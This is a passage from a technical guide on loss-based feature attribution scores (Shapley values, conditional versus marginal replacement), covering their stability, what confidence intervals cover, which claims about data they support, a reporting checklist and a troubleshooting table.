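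When the model changes, conditional scores are more stable than marginal ones. Lin and colleagues prove that the change in conditional scores depends only on how far two models differ on possible inputs, while marginal scores can also reflect differences on impossible ones. They compared two classifiers with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1) on data where the first two features were always equal, so the classifiers made identical predictions on all real cases. Their conditional Shapley values were nearly identical, but their marginal ones could differ greatly. The stability of conditional scores makes it harder for a developer to hide what a model uses. It is of little use in this example when features are removed one at a time, because both equal features then score zero in both models.

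How a method combines model outputs also affects how much errors in those outputs change its scores. With d features, the worst-case change in the scores, measured by Euclidean norm, is √(d + 1) times the norm of the errors across all coalitions for single-feature removal and √(2/d) times for Shapley values. For 30 features, these factors are 5.6 and 0.26. An error in the original prediction enters every single-removal score in full but has only a small weight in each Shapley value.

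These bounds are worst cases, and Lin and colleagues often observed much smaller changes. Their experiments also support weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a practical remedy. Neural networks trained with it had more stable Shapley values on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, with little effect on accuracy, though strong weight decay reduced accuracy on one set of photographs.

An analyst can test stability by changing the instance slightly and recomputing the scores with the same random draws. A large change in the scores doesn't always indicate an error, since the model may have a threshold nearby. Loss-based scores can also change more than the predictions do. For example, if the probability of the actual outcome falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the log loss rises by one bit.

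Scores should change when the model changes completely. You can test this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. Removal-based scores passed this test in Lin and colleagues' experiments, and on the wine data their similarity to the original scores fell faster than it did for two gradient-based methods. Passing is a minimum requirement, because useless scores can also depend on the weights.

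### What an interval covers

An interval around a score describes one source of uncertainty and treats everything else as fixed.

| Interval from | Accounts for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws from one sampler | The limited number of draws | Errors in the sampler and the model |
| Many plausible versions of the sampler | Limited data about the feature's distribution | A sampler of the wrong type, errors in the model |
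| The spread of scores over test instances | The limited test set, for a global score | Uncertainty about any one instance |
| Repeated training of the model | Variation between models | How well the method suits the question |

A credible interval for LUCID belongs in the second row. The interval's good coverage on artificial data depended on a sampler that could fit those data. None of the intervals accounts for the choice of loss or replacement distribution. The borrower's score can be 0.292 or 0.117 bits depending on the replacement distribution, and an interval around either number needn't contain the other.

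A valid interval for a global score takes more than a large test set, as Gnasso's work from September 2026 on conditional Shapley importance shows. His score uses squared loss and the model's own prediction as the reference. As with LUCID, the software never scores an instance with a sampler fitted to that instance, and it splits the draws into two batches to remove their bias. With n instances and a standard deviation s among their local scores, the 95% interval is

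average score ± 1.96 × s/√n.

Roughly, the sampler's error must also fall by more than half when the amount of data grows 16-fold. The guaranteed rate of improvement for DR-BART is slower, though it applies to a different measure of error.

With 500 instances and five independent normal features, the intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of simulations, depending on the feature. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for that pair fell to 73% and 68%, and more data did not fix it. Fitting a Gaussian copula to data with a different kind of dependence gave coverage of 80% and 88%. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends scoring the correlated features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

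An interval can be accurate but measure the wrong quantity. In another simulation, the model was 2x1 + x3, and an unused feature x2 had a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The true conditional Shapley importance of x2 is 1.28, and its interval excluded zero in all 60 repetitions. With marginal replacement, the true importance is zero, and the interval excluded zero in only 5% of repetitions. A conditional importance above zero therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, however narrow the interval.

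### Claims about the data

Scores describe a model, but scientists often want to learn about the process that produced the data. Ewald and colleagues separate three claims that a scientist might make about a feature:

- It carries information about the outcome on its own.
- It adds information to all the other features.
- It adds information to a particular set of features, such as the tests a hospital already runs.

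None of these claims implies another, so a single score can support at most one of them. For example, if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads, neither flip is informative alone, but each is essential once we know the other. A noisy copy of a useful feature, by contrast, is informative alone but redundant once we have the original.

An average conditional score above zero supports the second claim if the substitutes are accurate and the reference is the label. To support the third claim, the substitutes must be drawn conditional only on the chosen set. Using marginal replacement to support the first claim is common but risky, even when the features are independent. In the coin example, each flip gets a high marginal score under a perfect model, though neither flip alone predicts the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero average marginal score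 supports the first claim if the feature is independent of the others among cases with the same outcome, a condition the coin flips don't meet.

A score of zero justifies even weaker conclusions, partly because the score depends on the loss function. Suppose a feature affects only how widely the outcome varies, not its average. The best model under squared loss predicts the average and ignores that feature, so the feature scores zero under every type of replacement. A model that predicts the whole distribution, scored with log loss, could reveal the connection.

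These claims are all about averages over a population, so a single borrower's score doesn't support any of them. None of the scores show that missed payments cause defaults, either. Sarpong and Commey list reading scores causally among the errors in published work, along with treating a score as how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit.

### What to report

Someone else should be able to reproduce a score from its description. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for this in July 2026. The list below adapts it to scores based on loss, which also need a stated reference and order of averaging:

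- the version of the model, the output or class explained, and any recalibration
- the loss and its unit
- the reference, either the true outcome or the model's own prediction
- the order of averaging, either the average of the losses or the loss of the average
- the replacement distribution and the data behind it
- the sampler, its settings and its fit on held-out data
- the number of draws M, the random seeds and the standard error
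- the grouping, meaning which columns, pixels or words count as one feature
- any change made for display, such as dropping signs or rescaling
- the checks performed and any known weaknesses that apply

The description can be short. For the borrower who defaulted, the lender could write: "Removing the payment record raises the log loss by 0.100 bits. We used the true outcome and averaged the predictions before computing the loss. The weights are the shares of missed payments among borrowers with high debt, so there is no sampling error. We removed only the payment record and kept the debt fixed."

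When a result looks wrong, the symptom often points to the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores are much higher on training data | The model has memorised training cases | Use held-out data or cross-validation |
| Every score is near zero | Overconfident probabilities, or features that can replace one another | Recalibrate, then remove features in groups |
| A column that the model ignores has a nonzero single-removal score | A coding error or random behaviour in the model | Check the matching of rows and switch off the randomness |
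| The score changes with the random seed | Too few draws | Increase M |
| The average over seeds drifts down as M grows | Bias in the loss of the average | Increase M, or for squared loss split the draws into two batches |
| One score is enormous or infinite | A predicted probability of zero | Correct the probabilities and disclose the correction |
| The marginal score is far above the conditional one | Shared information or extrapolation | Inspect the predictions for the substituted cases |
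| Two conditional samplers disagree | At least one has the wrong distribution | Compare their fit on held-out data and on a simulated case |
| The score jumps after a tiny change to the instance | A threshold in the model or strongly correlated features | Compare the predictions, then try marginal replacement or a group |
| A method wins only one deletion test | The method and the test share a removal rule | Add a test with a different rule |
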